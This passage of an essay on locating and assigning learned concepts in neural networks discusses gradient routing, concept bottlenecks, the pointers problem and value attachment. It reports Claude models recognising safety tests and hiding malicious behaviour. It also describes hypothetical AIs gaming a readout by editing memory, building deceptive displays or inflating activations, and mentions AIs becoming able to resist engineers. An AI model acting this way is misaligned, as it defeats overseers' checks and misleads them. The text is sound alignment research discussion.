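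However, the lens captures only part of a concept. The researchers also measured each concept by example, recording the model's activity when they asked it to talk about the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. A few lens directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the resulting pattern. Swaps using this part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps using the rest. This part therefore controls what the model reports, but it may leave out much of what the network represents about trees.

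A concept can also influence the model without appearing in the lens. When the model continued a story set in the past, it used the past tense correctly, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only if the researchers asked when the story took place. Trees may therefore play a role in the model's calculations even if "tree" doesn't appear in the lens. The readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic method covers only concepts that have a single token. An outside write-up, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model.

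This method is strong evidence against the broadest form of claim B. An engineer can write the whole procedure before training, it needs no labelled examples, and it finds directions that affect the model's output. But it depends on a vocabulary that designers numbered in advance, and genes have nothing quite like that. The nearest equivalent may be the bodily signals in Kulveit's account, which also reach the network at known places but are far fewer and less specific than words.

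### Correcting the search

Researchers found the failures with French and with full stops because they could examine the finished network. They looked at what activated a feature, guessed what was wrong and tested the guess on new inputs. An engineer can do the same with her tree detector. If it fires at lawns or misses bare trees in winter, she adds photographs of them and fits it again.

The rule encoded in genes can't be revised for a particular child. Natural selection can change the rule over generations, but only in response to errors that affected survival or reproduction, and only for environments in which ancestors lived. The critic pointed out that people's values diverge in unfamiliar situations, as one would expect if a limited set of ancestral examples had defined them.

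Turner's engineer must write her utility function before training, but she can test her search on earlier networks and add the missing examples to the final version. She cannot correct an error that first appears in the final network. Even an engineer who could keep revising would correct only the errors she recognised, and she would not recognise that a diamond was missing if a convincing video showed it in place.

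Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, therefore have to repeat the search and its tests for every new network. A high score on familiar data and a sensible description are reasons to investigate a feature further, but neither shows what it will do on unfamiliar data. Intervening on the feature is a stronger check. In safety tests of Claude models, the Jacobian lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that did not appear in the answers, which suggested that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed these representations, the models sometimes showed malicious behaviour that had been hidden before.

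## Giving a concept its place before training

Claim A holds for ordinary training because the training rule treats interchangeable units alike. Designers can instead let pictures of trees change only certain units. They then decide beforehand where the network will store what it learns from those pictures, so they don't have to predict the location or search for it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, including Turner, October 2024) presented a general method for this.

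### Letting only some units learn

Take a network with one input *x* and two hidden units, whose activations add up to the output:

*y* = *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*

For every tree picture, *x* and the correct output are both 1. Ordinary gradient descent changes both strengths by the same amount at each step until they add up to 1. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient of *w*₂ by zero for tree pictures, so only *w*₁ changes. The table shows the strengths (*w*₁, *w*₂) after training from two starting points, one of which is the other with the units swapped.

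| Start | After ordinary training | After routing trees to unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| (0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.1) |

In ordinary training, swapping the units at the start swaps what they learn. With routing, unit 1 learns about trees whether or not the units are swapped, because the routing rule specifies it by position. Training no longer treats the units equally, so the odds of 1 in 4,096 no longer apply.

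In a larger network, the training program works backwards from the error *L*. To find how *L* depends on the output of some part *v*, it adds up the effects through every part *u* that *v* feeds into. Gradient routing puts a weight α in front of each of these terms:

∂̃*L*/∂̃*v* = Σᵤ αᵢ(*v*, *u*) · (∂̃*L*/∂̃*u*) · (∂*u*/∂*v*)

The tildes mark derivatives that include the weights. The subscript *i* stands for the training example, so the same connection can have a weight of 1 for a picture of a car and 0 for a picture of a tree. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 blocks learning along that path, and a negative weight reverses it.

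The weights affect only this backward calculation. In the program, a mask *m* replaces an activation *a* by

*m*·*a* + (1 − *m*)·stop(*a*)

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but counts as a constant when the program computes derivatives. If *a* is 3, the result is 3 for every *m*, while its derivative is *m*. All units therefore take part in every prediction, and only the learning differs. Once training is over, the network runs without masks or labels.

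### Digits, California and trees

Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on an autoencoder for handwritten digits, which compresses each image into 32 numbers and then reconstructs it. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the last 16. To check the result, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the last 16 numbers alone. The table gives this decoder's average error per pixel.

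| How they trained the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| All digits, no routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| All digits, no routing, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| All digits, routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Only 5–9, no routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With routing, the last 16 numbers contained almost nothing about the digits 0–4. This was hard to achieve because, as the last row shows, even an autoencoder trained without any 3s encoded a 3 well enough to reconstruct it, presumably since all digits consist of similar strokes. Routing worked only with a penalty on the total activity of the 32 numbers, which discourages the network from encoding more than it needs. Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural", and the digits separated less cleanly at other settings. Routing also split an image classifier, but made it significantly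 less accurate.

Their second experiment assigned a single word to a chosen place. They trained a language model with 303 million parameters (mostly connection strengths) on educational web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 for every entry of the residual stream except entry 0. After training, "California" was the output token whose direction lay closest to entry 0. "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida" ranked shortly after it, although they had not routed any of these words.

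When the experimenters added −30 to entry 0 after the tenth layer, four of five sample texts mentioned California, and the fifth was about the nervous system. None of the five samples without this change mentioned California. They used a negative number because the California tokens had ended up at the negative end of the axis; they had chosen the entry in advance, but not the sign.

The third experiment closely resembles Turner's own example. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on simple children's stories, a fifth of which contained "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals. They added 64 units to each of the first five layers and routed what the model learned from these stories to the new units. The strength of the routing depended on the word. They routed "tree", which occurred only in these stories, at full strength by multiplying the original units'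 gradients by −0.75, which reversed those units' updates. They routed "bird", which was about four times as common in these stories as in the others, more weakly, and did not route "the" at all.

They then deleted the 320 new units and briefly retrained the model on 64 of the other stories. In a larger run of the same kind, the model could still write a mostly coherent story about a kind girl named Lily, but its sentences broke down in a story that began with a big oak tree. Deleting the added units from a control model trained without routing made hardly any difference.

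Much of what the model had learned about trees was therefore in units that the experimenters had picked before training. Some of it was probably elsewhere, because after the deletion the model still predicted the routed words better on average than a model that had never been trained on the tree stories, although it did worse on the other words in those stories. The model also got worse at the remaining stories as the experimenters routed more data.

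### Why related knowledge follows

Nobody can label every sentence that teaches a model something about trees, but Cloud and colleagues found that incomplete labelling matters less than one would expect, an effect they call absorption. Routing a limited set of labelled examples creates useful features in the chosen region. These features also help predict related unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so the rest learns less about the subject.

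The two-unit network illustrates this. If both strengths start at 0 and no picture has a label, each unit ends up at 0.5. If labelled trees have already raised *w*₁ to 0.8, the error on the unlabelled trees that follow is only 0.2. Both strengths rise equally to remove it, so *w*₂ ends up at 0.1, a fifth of what it reaches without labels, even though no mask protected unit 2 from the unlabelled pictures.

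This requires the chosen region to take part in all predictions. In an older method, DEMix, one module handles the labelled examples and another handles everything else, so the first module can't reduce the error on an unlabelled tree story. Cloud and colleagues found that deleting DEMix's tree module removed knowledge of trees only if all the tree stories had been labelled. When some tree stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more of that knowledge than leaving the labelled stories out of training did.

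*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the concept still gets into the rest of the network under a stricter variant, selective gradient masking. In the original method, a mask on a unit's activation stops its incoming connections from learning, but its outgoing connections can still change. Selective gradient masking computes all the gradients, then sets those of every connection outside the chosen region to zero. It also switches the region off during some of the training on other data, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.

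They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and reserved a small part of each layer for Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens. The leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

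It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models.

Shilov and colleagues also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover the lost biology, compared with 50 steps for a model from which they had removed biology after ordinary training. The method made the model about 5–6% less efficient at learning the other subjects. Both models are tiny by current standards, and they present the results as a proof of concept.

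Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to 5 billion parameters and, in a small story model, to 20 separate subjects. Each subject has its own module, which the developer can switch on or off in each deployment. They measure what remains when a module is off by how much of its training an ordinary model would need to do equally well on the subject. With only half of the data labelled, the figure was 60% for their method and 85% for filtering out the labelled data. They deliberately left the separation incomplete because strict isolation made the model less competent. In their main experiment, the shared part of the network also learned from about half of the batches on the special subjects.

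The explanation for these results is less certain than the results themselves. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the Spanish part of the network, as absorption predicts, though the difference between the two languages was much smaller in the rest of the network. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, did not find such a strong separation in exploratory tests. They also distinguish two effects that the two-unit example does not separate: each update may get smaller because the network already predicts the training example, as happens in the two-unit network, or a smaller share of each update may go to the rest of the network. They call only the second effect absorption, and the two-unit network does not show it. Turner is also a co-author of this paper.

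Designers have to assign the place before the network learns the subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the masking rule to an already trained model. The rule keeps new material on the subject out of the original parts, but does not remove what training has already stored there. This limit doesn't affect Turner's engineer, who plans before training.

### One unit for each concept

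A more direct way to choose a concept's place is to build a layer in which every unit has a meaning from the start. In a concept bottleneck, the designers might decide that unit 7 stands for trees and unit 8 for cars. They label the training examples for both and train the network to reduce

error = task error + λ Σₖ (*c*ₖ − label *k*)²

where *c*ₖ is the activation of unit *k* and λ determines how much the labels count. The second term gives each unit a different target, so the units are no longer interchangeable. The final prediction depends only on the *c*'s. If the network has to judge whether a photograph was taken in a park, it can use the fact that there are trees, but it can't use anything for which the designers forgot to provide a unit.

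*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that bottlenecks often lower accuracy for this reason. Some designs add a side channel, a second set of activations *z* without assigned meanings, so that the prediction becomes *f*(*c*, *z*). This recovers information, but the network may then encode part of its information about trees in *z*. At least one design adds a training objective to remove the labelled concepts from the side channel.

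The labels also take a lot of work to produce. *Concept Layers* (2025) points out that choosing the concepts often takes experts or another language model, and that concepts chosen for one task may be of little use for another. One early text model needed several GPT-4 queries per example, and its developers could apply it to only 250 examples per dataset. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) avoids these queries and handles datasets of more than 500,000 examples.

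In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before its output. According to Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws*, the company labels its training data with a library of more than 33,000 concepts that stays the same across model sizes and training runs. If trees are in the library, an engineer can look up their place before training starts, and the same entry will stand for trees in the next model. Cloud and colleagues had suspected in 2024 that simple attempts to give many concepts their own regions would make a model much worse at its task.

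*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* reports that assigning concepts a place before training adds a small, constant overhead. *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Both claims come from the model's developer, Guide Labs. The model also has considerable room for knowledge without an assigned place. Besides the roughly 33,000 labelled concepts, Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes about 100,000 that the model learns on its own and a residual for everything else.

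A critic in a forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no effect on its decisions. A "tree" entry might activate at every tree while the model does its reasoning about trees elsewhere. The layer's position adds to this worry, because an entry just before the output resembles a classifier's reserved output for trees more than a concept deep inside a world model. The entry also can learn only what the labels convey about what counts as a tree.

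### A known region and a readable concept

To write number_of_trees(hidden state), Turner's engineer needs to know more than the concept's region. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a useful standard for when a unit stands for a concept such as "blue". The unit's activity should be high when the concept is present and close to zero otherwise, and changing that activity should push the model's output towards or away from the concept.

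Entry 0 in the California experiment clearly met the condition about output. But the tokens closest to it included "Massachusetts", which ranked above "Fresno", and "Japan" and "China" were among the first fifty. The entry seems to represent something like places, centred on California. A detector also has to stay inactive when the text is about something else, and measuring which tokens an entry promotes doesn't establish that it does.

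The added units in the story model are further from a readable concept. Deleting them shows that the model needed them for tree stories, but those stories are also about birds, forests and climbing. Some of the units might respond to trees, some to animals, and some to the grammar of sentences that often mention either. None of them has to contain a count. If the engineer subtracted points whenever the whole region was inactive, an AI could avoid the penalty by thinking about animals.

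The symmetry argument still applies inside the region. Training treats the 64 new units in a layer alike, so if one of them came to stand for trees, each would have a 1 in 64 chance of being that unit. Gradient routing narrows the candidates from thousands of units to 64, much as the predictable position of a cortical region narrows the candidates among neurons without identifying a particular one.

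A smaller region makes a search by example easier. Two hundred labelled photographs are far too few to determine a probe's weights across a whole layer, but they can determine all the weights of a probe restricted to 64 units, provided the activations vary enough. Before training, the engineer could write a procedure that routes the tree pictures to the region and then fits a probe there. The probe could still learn what a labeller would call a tree, and it would miss whatever the network had learned about trees outside that region.

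The second step of Turner's argument therefore holds for designers only under ordinary training. If they control which units learn from which examples, they can choose a region for a subject. If they also supply labels and accept the drawbacks, they can choose a single unit for a concept. The engineer Turner described in 2022 had neither option, because Turner took the training process as given and asked what she could write about its result.

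### Could genes do the same?

Turner also changed his mind about the genome. In August 2022 he put the probability that genes access several interesting mental events at 3%. On 21 October 2024 he raised it to 30%, citing gradient routing. He added that it is not clear that the genome can or does route learning to particular areas of the cortex, but that it seems possible.

To give a concept its place before training, genes would need a signal that marks an experience during learning as being about the right subject, and a way to make one area of the cortex learn more from marked experiences than other areas do. The crude brainstem detectors in Byrnes's theory could supply the signal. A detector for faces or large animals would miss many relevant experiences, but absorption suggests that not all of them have to be marked. The brainstem could make one area learn more by changing its learning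 rate whenever the detector fires. In Byrnes's account, brainstem signals already adjust learning rates, though for a different purpose.

This is only a sketch of a possible mechanism. The experiments on artificial networks show that a learning rule can put knowledge in a place chosen beforehand, but they provide no evidence that the brain uses such a rule. They only make it less surprising if evolution found one. Specialised areas, such as the one for written words, form where they do at least partly because of their long-range connections, and this explanation doesn't require the brain to mark individual experiences.

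If genes did route learning in this way, the brain would still have the engineer's remaining problem but not her tools for solving it. She can look inside the region or fit a probe there with examples she has collected. A genetically specified circuit could add up the activity of the whole region, but that signal is coarse. For death, the brainstem would also need some way to detect which of a child's experiences are about death.

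## Attaching values to a learned concept

Claim C is that nobody can tie a value directly to a learned concept. An engineer who finds the tree concept after training, or chooses its place beforehand, can put a readout of it into the line number_of_trees(hidden state) and let the AI maximise the result. But an AI that maximises that number doesn't necessarily value trees.

### A high reading without any trees

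Suppose the readout reports how many trees there are on an estate that now has 100, and the AI considers three plans.

| Plan | Actual trees afterwards | Reading after the AI carries out the plan | Reading while the AI imagines the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 50 oaks | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Edit its own memory | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Build a display that excites the readout | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

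If the goal is a high reading after the plan, the AI does best by editing its memory, because the function rewards it for believing there are trees. The engineer can avoid this by having the AI imagine the result of each plan and apply its present concept of a tree to that result. The AI can foresee that editing its memory would leave the estate with 100 trees, so it gives that plan a score of 100. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives the example of someone who loves the moon. He wouldn't make himself believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he judges that plan by what he cares about now.

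The display still scores highest, even though the AI may correctly represent that it isn't a forest. The readout is only a weighted sum of activations that the engineer fitted to ordinary photographs, and the activations that represent the display happen to make the sum large.

Such plans may be very rare. Suppose one plan in a million gets a falsely high reading, and the AI considers plans at random and picks the one with the highest reading. If it considers ten plans, the chance that at least one has a falsely high reading is 1 in 100,000. With a million plans the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is over 99.99%. A readout that works well for a weak planner can therefore fail for a strong one. A planner that looks for high readings, instead of considering plans at random, will find these plans even sooner.

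### When the concept changes

The AI may keep learning after the engineer attaches her readout. If the readout uses the direction (1, 0) and further training rotates the tree direction by 60 degrees, the reading for a tree falls from 1 to 0.5. She can correct this by refitting the readout, as long as the network still has a single concept that matches her examples.

An ontology shift, a change in the basic categories of the world model, may remove the concept to which values were attached. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the function may have nothing to refer to. The goal could instead be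 defined by the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes, but de Blanc rejects this because designers care about the outside world and the agent might manipulate its inputs.

His solution is to translate the new model's states into the old model's states and then apply the old utility function. For a new state *s*,

*U*new(*s*) = Σᵣ φ(*r*, *s*) *U*old(*r*)

where φ(*r*, *s*) is the probability that *s* corresponds to the old state *r*. To find φ, he also looks for a translation ψ in the other direction. (He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.) Let the tables *T*₀ and *T*₁ give the effects of an action in the old and new models. The translations are good if

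*T*₁ ≈ ψ*T*₀φ

which means that translating a new state into the old model, predicting the action's result there and translating back gives nearly the same answer as the new model does. He requires the same in the opposite direction, and he also requires the two models to agree on what the agent will observe.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five places. A computer search from random starting values found several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

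| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translation preserves the goal, because only the new right end gets a utility of 1. But suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third place. The translation would give a utility of 1 to the new fourth place and about 0.5 to the new third. In the old corridor, the third place from the left was also the second from the right, so the agent never had to distinguish the two descriptions. Its original goal doesn't determine which of the two new places it should prefer.

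The ends are easy to translate because the agent can see them, and de Blanc assumes that its sensors don't change. The ends resemble the anchors researchers use to compare networks. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also needs both models as complete tables of states, which nobody has for a neural network.

People seem to cope with such changes. Turner points out that they still love dogs after learning that dogs are made of cells, and he doubts that genes contain an algorithm for this. Pope thinks no special machinery is necessary. In his view, a learner has many overlapping ways of describing the world and uses different ones in different situations, so its values already extend across several of them before it learns about cells. It's also rarely useful to think of a friend as a collection of cells.

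The critic who proposed searching by example thinks people do sometimes have a crisis, for instance when physics makes them doubt free will. They then go back to cases they are sure about and look for something in the new view that covers those cases. If Pope is right, an AI with one readout fixed to one concept would lack the variety that protects people's values.

### Variables in the model and things in the world

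Even a concept that never changes is part of a model, but people want things to be true of the world. *The Pointers Problem* (2020), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes this difficulty. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, and they care about people they will never meet. But happiness is a latent variable, a hidden quantity that people infer from what they see and hear.

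In Wentworth's mathematical version, a person chooses actions to maximise

E[*u*(*X*)]

where *X* stands for the latent variables in the person's model and E is the expected value according to that model. The person can calculate only this estimate, yet wants *u* to be high for the actual values of *X*. An AI that wants to help has to work out what in its own model, or in the world, corresponds to *X*. Sometimes nothing does. Someone may value the happiness of ghosts, and there may be no ghosts.

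Wentworth describes an AI that has people rank possible worlds from pictures. People give low ranks to worlds with news pictures of mass graves, but don't notice killings that the pictures don't show. The AI concludes that they want mass killings to stay out of the news. It has optimised their estimate instead of what they care about, as the AI on the estate does when it builds its display.

The AI can't avoid the problem by choosing a different model of the world. It inherits the person's mistakes if it uses their model, but its own model may not contain the variables the person cares about.

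Wentworth uses trees as an example of a concept that does correspond to something, because examining one tree tells you about others, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that pattern. He expects some other concepts to be harder. In 2020, he considered the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

One commenter on the post argued that a very capable AI would understand English, so people could identify the concept by describing it. Finding the right variables would then be easy, and the remaining problem would be to make the AI care about them. Wentworth answered with the example of an AI that is rewarded in training whenever he presses a button. If he promises to press it if the AI designs a fusion power generator, the AI may understand exactly what he wants and still deliver a design with harmful side effects that he won't notice until afterwards.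 Another commenter doubted that a description would identify the concept, because the AI's concept of a fusion generator might cover only what makes one efficient, while the human concept includes safety.

Abram Demski, whose earlier writing gave Wentworth the name for the problem, thinks an AI should learn people's beliefs as well as their values. Even with the right utility function, an AI would make plans nobody could trust if it believed the moon was made of blue cheese. Since people's beliefs contain many errors, Demski wants the AI to use the beliefs they would endorse on reflection. If people value something that turns out not to exist, such as ghosts, the AI should learn how they think one ought to revise that value.

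### Pointing a search at a concept

Wentworth later proposed a way to use a concept once somebody has located it. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) assumes that the AI has concepts much like ours and a general search process, which takes a target and looks for plans that achieve it. Engineers would find the concept they want and the search process, then set the concept as the search's target. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

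He expects engineers would have to build the target from several of the AI's concepts, because they are unlikely to find it ready-made. They would also have to reset the target repeatedly during training, so that the AI doesn't acquire a harmful goal first. He guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express than "human values". *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that the AI may have a matching concept that is too fuzzy to serve as a target.

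If the method works, designers no longer have to worry that the AI will learn a goal other than the one they specified, but they still have to specify the right one. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

The commenters mostly argued about whether there will be a search to retarget. One thought that an advanced AI would rely mainly on learned shortcuts, because searching through huge numbers of plans takes too much computation. Wentworth replied that good search methods use shortcuts too, and that many of these work for any goal. The disagreement is easy to see in a maze. A* search, a standard method for finding a path, explores squares in order of

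distance travelled so far + estimated distance to the goal

If the AI estimates the remaining distance as a straight line,

√((*x* − *g*₁)² + (*y* − *g*₂)²)

an engineer can change the goal (*g*₁, *g*₂) and the estimate adjusts by itself. But if the AI has memorised how far each square is from the usual goal, its estimates will be wrong for a new one. Another commenter gave the example of a strong chess program. Someone could tell it to collect as many pawns as possible, but its rules for judging who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would be of no use for that.

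Wentworth pointed out that people can pursue very different targets, citing an acquaintance whose job had included calming neighbours during a party, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The first critic eventually agreed that a learned system could contain a general search able to pursue such varied targets, but still expected most systems to be much more specialised.

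*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the planning mechanism inside a recurrent network trained to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. This supports Wentworth's assumption that training can produce something like a search, but a mechanism learned for one puzzle may not work with other goals.

### Giving a concept a value

Byrnes's 2023 plan doesn't need a separate search process with a place for a target. It is for AI systems that use model-based reinforcement learning, which means that they learn a world model and also learn from rewards which actions and plans to prefer. Such an AI has a value function that scores its thoughts. Byrnes assumes that a thought's score is roughly a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it:

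score = *p*₁*V*₁ + *p*₂*V*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*V*ₙ

Here *V*ⱼ is the value of concept *j* and *p*ⱼ is its share of the thought. Suppose an engineer gives "tree" a value of 10 and everything else a value of 0. If the thought of planting an oak is 80% about trees, it scores 8. If the thought of hanging up a poster of an oak is 50% about trees, it scores 5.

Byrnes's example of a target is "human flourishing". Engineers could show videos to the AI, record which patterns are active when someone says these words, and use other tools to check that the patterns don't just represent a person speaking. They would then give the concept a very high value.

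This attaches a value directly to a learned concept, and it would be a counterexample to claim C if engineers could write the whole procedure before training. But the resulting AI would be a fan of the concept, like a person who suddenly adores the moon. That person will oppose a plan to blow up the moon and may want to travel there, but might also collect trading cards with pictures of it. Byrnes says he can't predict what an AI that felt this way about human flourishing would do, although he finds it plausible that the result would be good.

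He raises several problems himself. If every other concept has a value of zero, the AI may neglect useful things such as charging its battery. These things should therefore acquire some value of their own, but the AI might come to prefer them to the original concept. The engineers also have to make the change after the AI has learned the concept and before it is capable enough to stop them. Some concepts are hard to capture by example. To find the pattern for "I am being helpful", the engineers would need to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, but they can't tell from its behaviour whether it is sincere.

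*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* lists this plan as one of the two most practical its author has found. Byrnes has become more doubtful. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he writes that the plan has severe and possibly unsolvable issues. He worries most that the AI will keep learning and have to extend its concepts to situations that nobody considered when choosing the target. He also dislikes how much its motivation would differ from that of any agent that has ever existed.

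### A network that looks for cheese

Researchers have already found a goal-related representation in a small network and used it to redirect the network's behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues studied a network that others had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right corner.

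About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. The researchers looked at these maps and found 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was. To test them, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. They did this for 200 mazes and checked the network's most likely move at the point where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carried mostly, but not only, information about the cheese.

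The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to +5.5. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they calculated the probability of each step on the direct path to the chosen square and took the geometric mean:

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for changing one channel and 0.695 for changing all 11. If every step on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the network would follow the whole path only about 1% of the time. The network was harder to steer to squares far from its usual route to the top right. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any change to the channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

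This experiment also shows how hard it is to separate a goal from a belief. A commenter asked why the researchers described one of these channels as part of the network's motivation, when it might only encode where the cheese is. Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the calculation that draws the network towards a place, including information about the cheese's position. A mouse that goes to the wrong square because it thinks the cheese is there still wants cheese, and Turner agreed that changing beliefs would not be a reliable way to control a much smarter agent.

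The same question arises with another method the team tried, which uses a "cheese vector". Turner defines this as the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze. When the researchers subtracted the vector, the network ignored the cheese, though one commenter suspected that it no longer detected it. Turner also computed a vector that attracted the network to the top right corner, and found that the two vectors could be combined to some extent.

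*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the work to a network that has to collect several items. It finds that the network selects its next target mainly by spatial gating, in which strongly negative activity marks the regions of interest and becomes much more positive as the network collects the items there. An engineer looking for a separate channel for each goal might therefore not find one.

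Language models also respond to changes along a concept's direction. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" and changing the California entry both altered what the model wrote about, but an AI that constantly writes about trees may still do nothing to protect them.

### Training on the readout

The engineer could also use her readout during training, so that the network learns to behave in ways that raise it. This can fail if the training rule can change the activations the readout depends on. Suppose the readout is the activation of one unit, and the unit's function *f* leaves positive numbers unchanged. Whenever the unit is active, raising its offset *b* by 0.1 raises the reading by 0.1, whether or not there is a tree. Gradient descent will therefore increase *b*. To raise the reading by planting trees, the network would have to change many connections and learn a sequence of actions.

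The engineer can block this shortcut by treating the reading as a plain reward, without computing how it depends on the network's connection strengths. Training then reinforces whatever behaviour precedes a high reading, including both planting trees and building the display. She can refit the readout during training, but her labels may be ambiguous, as they were when she first searched for the concept.

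Training on a readout also makes it less useful as a check. A high reading used to be some evidence that the network was representing trees, but after training it may only mean that the network has learned to produce high readings. She would need a second checking method that played no part in the training, and the network's errors on the two methods might still be related.

### Values without an address

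Turner and Pope draw a more hopeful conclusion from the inaccessibility of concepts. If people come to care about their families and dogs even though genes can't locate these concepts, designers may also be able to shape an AI's values without access to its world model.

Reward learning suggests how it might work. Suppose that warm, soft touch produces an innate reward *r*, and that every concept active at the time gains value according to

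change in *V*ⱼ = η*r**a*ⱼ

A child strokes the family dog ten times. The reward is 1 each time, η is 0.1, and active concepts have an activation of 1. If "dog" is active on all ten occasions and "kitchen" on four, their values rise to 1.0 and 0.4. The genes need to specify only the touch detector and the learning rule. After that, even the thought of a dog in another town has a positive value. A real brain would need a subtler rule, since this one also gives "kitchen" a positive value.

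Asterisk proposes a similar "sweet lesson" of neuroscience, that some of the most relevant insights for AI alignment will probably come from studying how the brain's steering system teaches the learning system.

The maze network's designers rewarded it for reaching cheese, and it learned to pursue cheese even though they didn't know which channels would come to track it. But it also learned to go to the top right corner, a goal they hadn't wanted. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues could use three distances in the maze to predict, with 82.4% accuracy, whether it would reach the cheese. Turner takes this as evidence that training produces several goals, each more active in some situations than in others.

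Human affection for dogs has a similar limitation as evidence. It shows that a learned concept can acquire value without an address, but nobody chose in advance that people would value dogs. A designer has to produce a particular value, and people coming to value many things doesn't show that this is possible. The inference also depends on Turner's premise that genes don't reach learned concepts. If they do reach some, human values may depend partly on the kind of access that designers hoped to do without.

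Evolution also produces results that designers couldn't accept. A population can survive even if some members have no compassion, and Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that a human-like intelligence doesn't automatically include compassion. Most people usually care more about relatives than strangers, and Byrnes thinks the same social instincts that make people kind to their friends probably make them mean to their enemies. A powerful AI that treated most of humanity as strangers would be a poor result, even if its values had formed exactly as a person's do.

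Byrnes nevertheless draws on the human example in his other plan, which is to work out the innate drives behind compassion and the wish for approval and build something similar into an AI's reward function. At least a few people turn out wise and kind, which he considers evidence that such a plan could work in principle.

The argument is strongest if an AI learns much as people do. Pope gives reasons to think the details may not matter much. People who are blind from birth have no visual concepts, cultures differ in how they understand death, and physicists think about matter in unusual ways, but none of this seems to make them less moral. However, all these people have human brains and bodies, and nearly all of them grew up among other people.

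In his review of 2025, Byrnes says his biggest concern about copying human social instincts is that they may have good effects only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives in a human society where no one has too much power. These conditions might have to hold for as long as the agent runs. He doubts that AI developers could provide them, and he doesn't yet know what an AI with something like human social instincts would do.
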